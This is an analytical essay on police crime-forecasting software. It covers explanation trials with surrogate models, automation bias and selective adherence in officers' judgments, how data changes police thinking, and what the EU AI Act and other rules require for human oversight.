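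The analysts had a positive impression overall. They liked seeing information they hadn't had before, such as the number of crimes in a quarter, and two said they now understood the model better. Two also found the questions about the most and least important attributes relevant. The minimal-condition question asked which group of attributes predicted the result with the greatest certainty, but the analysts couldn't understand it. Some also struggled with the counterfactuals, even when the wording wasn't the problem.

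The analysts struggled most with the attributes, which were statistics such as the number of offences within a certain radius and period, or the average time between them. The analysts thought about burglary in terms of seasons, motorways and residents. One said an ideal explanation would be that a quarter isn't important because the people there have little purchasing power and can't afford watches, so nobody burgles them. Another could not connect what the tool showed with their own idea of how SKALA worked.

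Beer and colleagues call this a mismatch of language. They also found a mismatch about relevance, because the analysts distinguished what interested them personally from what they needed for their job. One said that knowing which attributes were important would matter if these included something patrol officers could use, such as the time of year.

Analysts also had questions that they couldn't answer with the tool, for example about the times of the offences or the offence codes. One wanted to know why the model had not marked a certain area. Explaining this would be useful, because analysts normally review only the marked quarters.

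We can't tell from the trial whether the tool improved the analysts' decisions, because Beer and colleagues decided against quantitative measures with only four participants. The tool made analysts aware of doubts that SKALA's finished forecasts had hidden from them through uncertainty absorption. A department that introduced such a tool would have to decide what analysts should do about these doubts.

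### Explaining a copy of the model

Beer and colleagues had no access to SKALA's own model, so the tool explained a surrogate model that they had trained to imitate SKALA's past results. They reduced the 120 attributes in the data to ten and merged SKALA's two risk categories into one.

The surrogate did not imitate SKALA very closely. In some regions, it had a recall of 0.25 and a precision of about 0.63. If SKALA had marked 100 quarters there, the surrogate would have marked about 40, of which 25 were among SKALA's 100. In other regions, recall was 0.51 and precision 0.22, so the surrogate would have marked about 230 quarters to match 51 of SKALA's 100. An analyst who asked about a quarter that SKALA had marked could therefore get an answer from a surrogate that had not marked it. This would happen for about 50% to 75% of the quarters SKALA marked, depending on the region.

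Beer and colleagues reasonably consider this good enough for a first look at how analysts use such a tool, but a police department shouldn't use this surrogate's explanations to decide which forecasts to drop.

Reducing the data to ten attributes may also have removed some of the information the analysts wanted. The selection method tests each attribute separately, so it can discard one that matters only in combination with others, such as a motorway junction that raises the risk only where there are detached houses. The remaining ten were mostly about past offences. SKALA's data also cover buildings, infrastructure and social conditions, but the surrogate's explanations could include little about these, even if they had influenced the forecast. The analyst who wanted to hear about purchasing power may have been asking about something that SKALA's model used but the surrogate left out.

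A surrogate model can reproduce every forecast of the original model and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a city has many recent burglaries in every area near a railway station and nowhere else. The original model flags these areas because of the burglaries. A surrogate trained on its forecasts might flag them because of the stations, and the two maps would be identical. If burglaries near one station stopped, the original would no longer flag that area, but the surrogate still would.

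This problem affects counterfactuals most, because they describe situations that may not occur in the data. The surrogate's explanation would be that the quarter would be unmarked if it were further from the station, which is false for the original model. Beer and colleagues suspect that the counterfactuals their analysts found unintuitive may not reflect SKALA's real model, but they think the real model does share the problem with the attributes.

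LIME adds another layer of imitation, since its simple formula imitates the surrogate, which imitates SKALA. The state police have access to their own model, so they could avoid one layer by running the explanation software on it directly. With a logistic regression, such as the one in the Dutch Crime Anticipation System, they could avoid both layers by calculating the contributions from the weights.

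### Do explanations fail, or do they answer the wrong questions?

These studies can be read as showing that explanations do little to help police judge forecasts. The best evidence is the experiment by Selten and colleagues. Its reasons were short, concrete and in everyday language, so officers can't have dismissed them as too scientific, but trust barely changed.

In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found that any form of explanation for a recommendation strengthened citizens' trust. They suggest that people may respond to the effort of explaining, regardless of what the explanation contains. The participants were using a digital public service and had no forecasts to judge. But if officers reacted the same way, a bad explanation would be worse than none, because it would make a faulty forecast more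 convincing.

The other reading is that explanations could help, but these ones didn't give police officers the information they wanted. In *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024) studied Dutch police employees who use a text classifier, software that sorts documents into categories. The employees cared a lot about whether an explanation was usable and useful, and less about whether it made the model interpretable. Classifying text is a different task from forecasting crime, but the finding fits what the SKALA analysts said about relevance. It also fits the case of the Dutch intelligence officer who only wanted to know whether a forecast was based on past crime or on residents' characteristics.

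Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, make a broader version of this argument. They claim that designers will always fall short if they only try to improve the explanation, because understanding also depends on the reader's experience, colleagues and organisation. In their example, a program shows a doctor which symptoms led to its diagnosis, but not that its data include few patients like this one or that the nurses have noticed something else. A patrol officer might similarly need to know that a housing estate is so new that the model has only three months of records for it. That would be a better reason to doubt the forecast than most feature-importance scores.

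The second reading fits the evidence better. The Dutch officers got reasons they probably already knew, and the participants in the eight-round experiment got a confidence score that was probably unrelated to the right answer. The SKALA analysts got statistics from a copy of the model. None of these studies gave police new and reliable information about whether to act on a forecast, so the lack of a clear benefit isn't surprising.

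Better explanations may not help, since none of the studies shows that police make better decisions when somebody answers the questions they actually ask. Supporters of explanations could also dismiss every failed trial by arguing that it used the wrong ones. According to *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025), little is known about what users in law enforcement think of AI assistance in their everyday work, so designers would first have to find out what questions these users have.

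Researchers could test whether explanations help by giving analysts 200 old forecasts, 100 of which rest on a known error, such as a miscoded larceny or a burglary series that had ended when police arrested the burglar. Half of the analysts would also get the kind of explanations that analysts had asked for beforehand. If analysts with explanations rejected 50 of the faulty forecasts and those without rejected 20, and both groups rejected the same number of sound ones, the explanations would have helped. If both groups rejected 20 of the faulty forecasts, it would be much harder to argue that explanations fail to help because they are the wrong type.

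### Turning the analysis into a narrative

The SKALA analysts suggested that forecasts would be easier to understand if the explanation formed a meaningful narrative, using concepts from their own picture of burglary. For the quarter in the invented example, a short explanation might read: "The model marked this quarter mainly because of two burglaries in the past two weeks. There were also five in the year before. If one of the two recent cases turns out not to be a burglary, the mark no longer applies. The motorway junction makes little difference."

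This narrative contains a feature-importance explanation and a counterfactual, both described as events that an analyst can look up. It could also include the case numbers, so the analyst knows which two reports to read. A statistic such as the average time between offences would be written as "there has been a burglary here about every six days". Nothing in the text goes beyond the model's calculation.

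The analyst's story about the watches does go beyond what the model shows. Even if SKALA's model gives a lower risk to quarters with little purchasing power, this shows only that police have recorded fewer burglaries there. Burglars may avoid these quarters because there is little to steal, or residents without insurance may not bother to report break-ins, and the model can't show which explanation is right. Police would have a reason to patrol elsewhere in the first case, but to encourage residents to call them in the second.

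Kaur and colleagues argue that people who have a plausible explanation aren't inclined to look for a more accurate one, so a reader may accept whichever story comes first. They derive this from a theory of how people in organisations make sense of events, so it is a prediction rather than a finding about police officers. It is still a good reason to be careful with narratives, which are attractive because they are plausible. Analysts can at least tell when they haven't understood an explanation full of statistics.

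One precaution would be to put what the model calculated and what a person has concluded under separate headings. The sentence about the two burglaries would go under the first, and any idea about why burglars like the area would go under the second, with the name of the analyst who wrote it. Kaur and colleagues also suggest showing cases with similar inputs and a different result. For a burglary forecast, the narrative could include the fact that only one of the last 25 quarters with this pattern had a burglary in the following week.

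They also argue that explanations work less well if people get them before they have had a chance to think about the prediction. A tool could therefore show analysts the forecast first and the narrative later. In the eight-round experiment, participants who got an explanation saw it together with the AI's choice, so the experiment didn't test whether a delay would help.

Either analysts or a program could write the narratives. Analysts know the area and the vocabulary, but the Dutch intelligence officers who added local details to forecasts ended up replacing the forecasts altogether. A program could keep the text closer to the calculation. However, if it used a surrogate model like the one in the SKALA trial, it would often produce a convincing explanation that didn't match how SKALA had made the forecast.

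## How working with data changes police thinking

An officer who sees a forecast at every briefing may gradually come to think differently about places and people, whether or not anyone explains the forecast. Researchers and police have described five such changes. Officers may accept outputs without checking them, follow only the advice that suits them, see a marked area or person as more suspicious, lose local knowledge and skill, or reason from patterns instead of the facts of a case.

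Kaufmann set out to learn whether algorithms influence how officers react to crime, and even what they consider a crime, but she wrote at least as much about the people who build and use the software. Her interviews couldn't measure a change because she had no earlier ones to compare them with. Most research on police and forecasts has this limitation, and some of the better-controlled evidence comes from people who aren't police officers.

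### Accepting outputs unchecked

Automation bias arises because checking an algorithm's output takes time and usually turns up nothing. If one output in 50 is wrong and an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one, she will spend an average of more than eight hours for every error she finds. Her colleagues will probably notice the lost time more than the mistake she prevented.

Some police also overestimate the knowledge behind the outputs. One told Kaufmann that when the police do something to a citizen, "it's based on a higher level of knowledge". She replies that people who think this often overlook how many human decisions went into that knowledge. An officer who forgets that colleagues miscode burglaries has little reason to check the data for those errors.

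Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested for automation bias with 605 people in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Those who believed that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert. The researchers got the same result in a second experiment with 904 people and a third with 1,345 Dutch civil servants.

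This is good evidence against the idea that people defer to advice just because it comes from a machine. It doesn't show that the participants checked the advice carefully enough. If 60 percent of people followed a bad prediction from an algorithm and 60 percent followed the same prediction from an expert, the comparison would show no automation bias, even though most people in both groups made a mistake. A police department would care more about that error rate than about the lack of a difference between the groups.

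West Midlands Police recently relied on AI output without checking it. In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The force had supplied intelligence for the decision, including a reference to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, acknowledged in January 2026 that Microsoft Copilot had produced the false reference.

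Copilot generates plausible text on request and doesn't forecast crime. But anyone could have looked up the match within minutes, while an officer can't look up a 4 percent risk of burglary. If police sometimes skip such an easy check, they may well skip harder ones too, although one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found that confirmation bias had influenced how the force handled the intelligence. The police may have missed the error because they trusted the software, or because the match supported a ban they already favoured.

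### Following only congenial advice

Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes. In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

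| Participants | Followed an algorithm more than an expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted an ethnic stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people in the Netherlands | No | Not tested |
| 904 people in the Netherlands | No | Yes |
| 1,345 Dutch civil servants | No | No |

The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also have been less prone to this bias before the scandal. The experiments can't separate the two explanations.

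None of the three experiments was about policing. The closest evidence from policing is the experiment by Selten and colleagues, in which Dutch officers trusted advice more if it matched their own judgment. Trusting advice for that reason can be sound, whereas the teacher's ethnic background gave participants no good reason to think the prediction was more accurate.

### Why one remedy doesn't fix both

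A police department worried about automation bias might tell officers to rely more on their own judgment, but this could make selective adherence worse. In an invented example, a tool flags 20 people from group A and 20 from group B, and half the flags in each group are wrong. At first, officers act on all 40 flags, including the 20 wrong ones.

After the new instruction, they reject 12 flags, 2 in group A and 10 in group B. They split the rejections this way because they share a stereotype about group A, and they don't look for evidence about which flags are wrong. On average, half of the rejected flags are correct.

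| | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that officers act on, group A | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Flags that officers act on, group B | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share of those flags that are wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Flags that officers reject | 0% | 30% |

Officers are no better at recognising errors, and they now treat the two groups differently. A supervisor who saw only the last row might conclude that they had started to think critically.

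If officers have to justify every rejected flag in writing and can accept one with a single click, they will have fewer opportunities to favour one group, but they will probably accept more mistaken flags.

To reduce automation bias, a department has to get officers to look at the evidence before they accept an output, for example by opening the two burglary reports that a forecast mainly depends on. To reduce selective adherence, it has to make officers apply the same standard to every case. It could require officers to give a reason for accepting an output as well as for rejecting one, compare rejection rates between groups, or hide a person's name and ethnic background while the officer checks the evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc planned another experiment to test whether people show less selective adherence if they know beforehand that they will be accountable for the decision.

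### Seeing a marked area or person as more suspicious

Expectations can change how an officer interprets ambiguous behaviour. A man who sits in a parked car for 20 minutes may be waiting for his daughter, but an officer who has just read that car thefts are likely in that street may take him for a lookout. No controlled test has shown that forecast maps have this effect on officers. The nearest evidence from real policing is Jabri's tentative finding that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose in the boxes marked on the maps, but arrest figures don't record what officers were thinking.

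One person behind the software told Kaufmann that the program was meant to identify the highest risk, and that "we didn't want police officers to interpret this output too literally". The interviewee was concerned that an agency that simply sent saturation patrols to every hotspot would be policing poor minority communities, which was not the program's purpose.

An officer's own experience could then seem to confirm the suspicion. Suppose 2 percent of drivers everywhere carry something illegal, and over a year an officer stops 500 drivers in marked areas and 100 elsewhere. She will find about ten offences in the marked areas and two elsewhere. If she remembers the finds but not the number of stops, she may conclude that drivers in the marked areas are five times as likely to be offenders, though the rate is the same in both places. This resembles the feedback loop in police records, but it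 happens in her memory, so correcting the training data won't remove it.

Data can also make a particular person seem suspicious. A police interviewee in Kaufmann's work described software that connects someone to a group of criminals even if no database lists that person as convicted or suspected. The link could be a valuable discovery, but the person could also be a cousin or a neighbour. An officer who sees the link before meeting the person may find it hard to treat an innocent explanation as equally likely.

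### Area knowledge and the screen

The sociologist Egon Bittner, who studied American patrol officers in the 1960s, described how they used what he called area knowledge. Officers can't know every person, place and event on a beat, so according to Bittner they use what they do know to interpret what they don't, "through extrapolation and analogy". For example, an officer who knows when the bakery staff arrive won't be surprised by a light there at four in the morning, but may wonder about a light in the chemist's next door, even though she has probably never memorised a rule about lights.

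Bittner also pointed out that police methods depend on how people live. Police can easily find someone who has an address, an employer and relatives. On skid row, a poor district where many residents had none of these, the usual ways of finding a person did not work. A database has the same weakness, because a search by address can't find someone who doesn't have one.

At a public meeting in July 2018, a police department in the Washington, D.C. area described an investigation that combined both kinds of knowledge. A series of burglaries had most often happened on Wednesdays, so the department sent out 12 officers on a Wednesday night, some with in-car computers for looking up number plates. A sergeant checked a passing car and saw that it was a rental. She became suspicious when it passed again. A resident then reported a strange car, the dispatcher read out its number over the radio, and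 the sergeant recognised it. She got out to look around, heard a loud bang, and found a masked man by a ladder leaning against a house. He escaped, but the police had the number of his car.

The records supplied the night of the week, and the screen in the police car showed that the passing car was a rental. Neither could have shown that it was odd for this car to come past twice, or that the bang was worth following up. Unlike the sergeant's knowledge of the area, though, a database still holds the number plate after the sergeant moves to another district, and a new colleague can look it up on his first day.

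Officers could lose some of their knowledge of an area if they spend their time there looking at a screen. One of Kaufmann's interviewees opposed real-time forecasts because officers would "spend more time on their iPhones" than on what was going on around them. Another feared an attitude of "the computer will take care of it and the police will fix it", which could also make residents less watchful. Criminologists who write about an "abstract police" worry more broadly that officers are becoming more distant from the public and more dependent on information systems.

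These are warnings, and nobody has measured a loss of skill. Observations of police also show some gains in knowledge. The Philadelphia officer learned more about her district when she followed a forecast to unfamiliar streets, and the Dutch intelligence officers learned more about theirs by asking patrols about locks and lighting. They all had to leave the screen or ask someone who had. An officer who only drives to a marked square, parks and reads the next forecast will probably learn much less.

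### Daily work with POL-INTEL

The Danish police introduced POL-INTEL, a much larger system than a forecast map. The American company Palantir Technologies produced the platform, which combines data from different databases and lets officers analyse and visualise it. The Danish police called it a "super weapon" and a quantum leap in law enforcement. If working with data quickly transformed police thinking, the change would probably be visible among officers who use POL-INTEL.

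For *The Digital Leviathan*, Karlsson (2024) interviewed police officers and others, studied internal police handbooks, and traced how data about people the police had profiled moved through the criminal justice system. He found that the promised new working methods were rarely fully introduced or successful. The platform he studied was also a management tool meant to limit or direct officers' discretion. This led to conflict within the police, but officers kept significant discretion.

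His findings are a reason to doubt claims that a new data system soon makes officers think like statisticians. They also suggest how prejudice can persist when officers rely on data. Karlsson argues that racially biased profiling by officers feeds biased data into POL-INTEL. Suppose an officer stops a young man six times because of his appearance and records each stop. A colleague who later looks him up may think that he is often in trouble, and can sincerely believe that she is acting on facts even though the entries result from the first officer's prejudice.

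Karlsson traces several feedback loops of this kind, including ones in which police predictions and the official classification of some areas as "ghettos" influence how the state governs. He uses "prediction in action" for all the ways police try to anticipate crime, with or without a forecasting program. By this definition, an officer who expects trouble from a man with six entries is making a prediction even if the software calculates nothing. The broad definition fits the history of POL-INTEL, which the Danish police first presented as predictive and which later lost that label.

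### Reasoning from patterns

Galis, Gundhus and Vradis claim in *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing* (2025), a book about police technology in northern Europe, that management based on computation has changed how we think, "from causality to correlations and probabilities". Kaufmann makes a similar claim about police, citing her 2018 chapter *The Co-Construction of Crime Predictions* for the point that forecasting software prioritises detecting patterns as a way of understanding the world.

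Neither claim is based on a comparison of officers before and after they started using data. Galis and colleagues take theirs from earlier theory, and they acknowledge in their preface that "we know very little" about how police adopt big data or what the consequences are. Officers also looked for patterns long before they had software, as the example of the bakery light shows. If data has changed anything, it may be that officers can now find a pattern in thousands of cases without knowing much about any of them.

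The department near Washington also analysed location data from a burglary suspect's phone. Its crime analyst told the meeting that whenever the burglaries happened, the suspect had come to the city. He immediately added that this was not enough to send anybody to jail, because a person might come to see a friend or like walking there.

How strong such a match is depends on how the police found it. Suppose a typical visitor comes to the city on one night in five, at random, and there were burglaries on five separate nights. The probability that an innocent visitor was there on all five is:

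0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100

If the police already suspect one man because of his car, a match on all five nights is strong additional evidence. If they instead search the phones of 50,000 such visitors, about 16 innocent people will match (50,000 × 0.00032), so the matches are only a list of people to look into. An officer who reasons from the pattern alone could easily miss this difference, because each person's movements would look just as incriminating on a map.

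Police can also misread patterns in their own results. The department credited the man's arrest in 2016 with a fall in burglaries from 126 in 2015 to 55 in 2018. If the 2018 figure included only burglaries up to the meeting in mid-July, the city was on course for about 100 that year, roughly a fifth fewer than in 2015. The arrest may not have caused all of that decrease.

Hildebrandt (2016) takes a legal theory perspective in *New Animism in Policing*. She compares the calculations of large data systems to a "digital unconscious" because they are as hard to grasp as our own unconscious. She also speculates that they disrupt "double contingency", a sociological term for how two people each act on what they think the other expects. COHUBICOL's *Broken promises of AIMO* (2019), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the idea with the line "I am you to you, me to myself".

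Many drivers slow down when they see a patrol car. The officer knows this and doesn't take it as a sign of guilt, and the driver can rely on the officer to understand. If software flags sudden braking as suspicious, this mutual understanding no longer helps, because the driver doesn't know what the software counts and can't explain himself to it. Hildebrandt wants to restore this mutual understanding, known as double contingency, in data-driven policing to strengthen the rule of law. Her argument is theoretical and offers no evidence about how officers think, but it suggests that police should ask people for their side before acting on a pattern.

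### What data can correct

Data can also improve police thinking, because officers' own impressions are often poor evidence. Suppose a gang commits 12 burglaries with the same unusual tool across six beats, each with three shifts. There are 18 combinations of beat and shift, so most officers will know of at most one burglary, and none will see a series. An analyst with all 12 reports could find the series in an afternoon, if officers recorded the tool.

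One of Kaufmann's interviewees thought that officers may not understand how community conditions influence individual behaviour. Software that takes these conditions into account might change their ideas about why crime happens in one place but not another. A correlation between poverty and burglary doesn't explain either one, but it could at least make an officer question the belief that an area has more crime because its residents are bad people.

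Another interviewee argued that officers are biased, and that algorithms may be biased too but make decisions faster. Speed does not make a biased decision any better. A stronger argument for data is that people can check records for bias more easily than they can check an officer's thinking. In the traffic stop example, the officer believed that drivers in marked areas were five times as likely to be offenders. She could see from a table that 10 finds from 500 stops in marked areas and 2 from 100 elsewhere are the same rate, 2%.

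She can use the table to correct her mistake only if the records include the stops that found nothing. If officers record only their finds, the data will contain the same mistake and seem more authoritative. Similarly, in the POL-INTEL example, an entry that states why the officer stopped the young man and what the stop found would help a colleague, whereas a bare count of six would mislead her. Victims' reports have gaps but can provide another check.

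### What a before-and-after study would have to measure

To find out whether forecasts change how officers think, researchers would have to test the same officers before the software arrives and again after they have used it for perhaps a year. The tests would need cases with known answers, so that researchers could tell a change in judgment from a change in opinion.

| Possible effect | What to measure each time |
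|---|---|
| Accepting outputs unchecked | How many recommendations with planted errors officers accept, and whether they open the record that contains the error |
| Following congenial advice | How often they follow the same recommendation when only the person's ethnic background differs |
| Greater suspicion | How they rate identical videos of ambiguous behaviour, with and without a forecast for that street |
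| Loss of local knowledge | What they know about their own beat without a screen, and what they notice on a patrol there |
| Reasoning from patterns | Whether their written reasons refer to the facts of the case, and whether they change their minds when a fact contradicts the pattern |

For the first test, officers who have never used the software could receive recommendations on paper from an unfamiliar system. Researchers should also run some of the later tests with the software switched off, because officers may make better decisions with it but become worse at making them without it. A test with the software on would show only the improvement.

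A comparison group is necessary because police thinking can change for reasons other than the software, such as a scandal, a new chief or a high-profile murder. A force that plans to introduce the software everywhere could choose at random which districts get it first and compare them with those still waiting.

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose half of the officers without the software accept a faulty recommendation, and researchers want to detect an increase to 60 percent among those with it. They would need about 385 independent answers per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 percent significance level. But answers from the same officer aren't independent. If each officer judges ten scenarios and an officer's answers have a moderate correlation of 0.2, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which gives about 1,080 answers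 from 108 officers in each group. If whole districts receive the software together, the study would need even more officers, because colleagues in the same district influence one another.

Researchers would also have to track officers who leave or transfer. If those who distrust the software leave, average trust in the department will rise even though nobody has changed their mind.

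## What meaningful human oversight requires

Human oversight means the arrangements for people to detect and correct a system's errors or to stop its use. Most laws on police algorithms rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, but that person may be an officer who has stopped looking for errors after a year of mostly sound recommendations. A police force can have oversight arrangements in its written policies without catching any errors.

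### What the law requires

The most detailed rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes several police uses. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide, Article 26(2) makes the organisation using the system responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

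Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that overseers find errors. An officer can be aware of automation bias and still accept a wrong score. The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from biometric data, which requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't cover crime forecasts, and even for biometric matches, lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider it disproportionate.

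Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act prohibits using software to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits and characteristics, as quoted in *Article 5*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. Software may still support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

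The scope of the EU ban on decisions based solely on automated processing depends largely on how courts interpret "solely". EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, so a score calculated from a criminal record is probably profiling. A police force could argue that the ban doesn't apply because an officer also reads the file. If courts accepted a quick glance as enough, almost any score could escape the ban.

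The Act classes software as high-risk if it predicts a person's offending without relying solely on profiling, or if it estimates a person's risk of becoming a victim. The European Commission's guidance page *Law Enforcement* gives domestic violence risk assessment as an example, so Spain's VioGén would probably count as high-risk.

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise exceptions, but must provide safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far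 the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't specify how much time a reviewer must spend on a case or what they must know.

### Why most forecast maps fall outside these rules

| Rule | Person-based scores | Place-based forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality | Not covered, because the ban concerns predictions about people |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Covered if the use is on the high-risk list | Covered only if the system is also meant to predict specific people's offending |
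| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Covered if no human takes part in a significant decision | Hardly ever covered |
| UK Act of 2025 | Covered if human involvement in a significant decision isn't meaningful | Hardly ever covered |

The European Commission says in its guidance that a system estimating crime risk for a location falls outside the high-risk category for predicting victims, because it assesses people only "by virtue of them being in a risky area". It would be high-risk if it were also meant to predict that a specific person will commit a crime there. On this reading, SKALA's weekly map of burglary risk would not need to meet Article 14. The data protection rules hardly apply either, since sending a patrol to a city quarter is not a decision about an individual, and an officer makes any later decision to stop somebody.

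The Dutch nuisance forecast to which an intelligence officer added a suspect's name is a harder case. It would probably matter little to the suspect whether the software or the officer chose his name, but lawyers could argue about whether regularly adding names makes predicting individuals part of the system's purpose.

The ban in Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported about a year later that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's bans. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed the oversight rules. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include policing, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on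 AI has been published* says the Omnibus also clarifies a grace period for older systems. The 2024 version of the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply. As of October 2026, therefore, Article 14 doesn't yet oblige any European police force to oversee a crime forecast.

### Can people do what the rules expect?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that overseers must be able to override the algorithm, understand it, and avoid relying on it too much. Green argues that the evidence is against all three requirements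 as safeguards.

People often have the power to override an algorithm but use it badly. In a London trial of live facial recognition, police officers judged the software's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, often to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. Several studies found that judges were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

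It is hard to help people understand algorithms. In experiments that Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions. Some increased trust in wrong recommendations, and in one study this happened even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. The police trials of explanations are consistent with these results, but they do not show whether better explanations would help.

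People over-rely on algorithms even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. An algorithm can also influence people who don't simply follow it. In simulated cases, judges, law students and lay people who saw a risk assessment gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations. A custody officer who sees a reoffending score might pay less attention to whether a suspect needs help with an addiction.

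Asking people to supervise software that predicts better than they do creates a more basic problem. A police force buys the software because its officers don't predict crime well enough, then makes the same officers responsible for checking the software's predictions. Green argues that judging whether an algorithm's prediction is right is harder than making one's own.

Green also thinks that human oversight protects the wrong people. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators made a serious mistake, but they hadn't chosen the system. Green thinks that the chief and the vendors bear more responsibility, and that requiring human review makes it easier for them to blame the reviewer.

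His alternative is to put the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the use is acceptable, why the decision doesn't need more human discretion than the algorithm allows, and why the algorithm is trustworthy. It would also need evidence from experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, that people can oversee this algorithm. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report and could reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure since 2018, under which city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

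### How strong is this argument?

People do sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. Green himself cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff overrode many mistaken scores. Similarly, staff in Bristol noticed vulnerable children disappearing from a list. These workers had information about families beyond the score, whereas an officer checking a facial recognition match mostly has the same two pictures as the software. Oversight may therefore work when the overseer has information that the model lacks.

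Decisions can also improve when oversight is weak. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate even if they choose badly when to depart from it. If officers alone would misjudge 200 of 1,000 cases, and officers with the software would misjudge 110, the force makes 90 fewer errors with the software, even though the software alone might have misjudged only 100. The software would pass Green's test, which is whether the algorithm improves human decisions. Poor quality control is therefore not always a sufficient reason to reject a tool.

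Some of the judges' overrides may have been justified. A judge can detain a defendant because he threatened a witness, which a score for reoffending may not reflect. That defence is much less convincing for the racial disparities, unless Black defendants differed in some relevant way from others with the same score.

The most serious objection to Green's proposal is that he demands empirical evidence that human oversight works but offers none that his alternative, review by a city council, keeps harmful algorithms out. He concedes that robust public participation is an "open challenge". A council depends heavily on information from the police, and a majority of residents may approve patrols that mainly affect a minority.

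Institutions can do things that a patrol officer can't, such as correcting the data, changing the threshold for a flag or cancelling the contract. It therefore seems right to require a police force to show that its officers can oversee a tool before it relies on them to do so, although the evidence doesn't establish that they never can.

### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 scores, of which 100 are wrong, and officers override 50 scores. Each score is either right or wrong, so an override corrects an error if the score was wrong and creates one if it was right.

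| | Mostly good overrides | Mostly bad overrides | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Errors created | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Errors after review | 90 | 110 | 140 |

The override rate is 5 percent in all three columns, about the same as the rate reported for VioGén, but the number of remaining errors ranges from 90 to 140.

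The officers in the middle column have some skill at spotting errors. Forty percent of the scores they override are wrong, compared with 10 percent if they chose scores at random. They still make the results worse, because overrides reduce total errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. When a tool is right 90 percent of the time, officers need to be very selective to improve on it.

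A low override rate can be a reason to investigate. According to Green, European and British data protection regulators warn in their guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But the rate would be a harmful target, because a force worried about seeming to rubber-stamp scores could raise it by overriding them at random, as in the last column.

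Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. If the 50 overrides all raised low scores for women who had reported domestic violence, the middle column would mean that 20 women correctly got more protection and 30 got more than they needed. A police force might reasonably prefer these overrides to leaving the scores alone, even with 110 errors instead of 100. To judge this, it would have to know which kind of error its officers were making, and the override rate doesn't show that.

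### Helping officers find errors

Officers can record their own judgment before they see the software's forecast. Green cites two experimental studies in which people worked better with algorithms when they made a preliminary decision first. He considers the approach promising but thinks it needs more evaluation.

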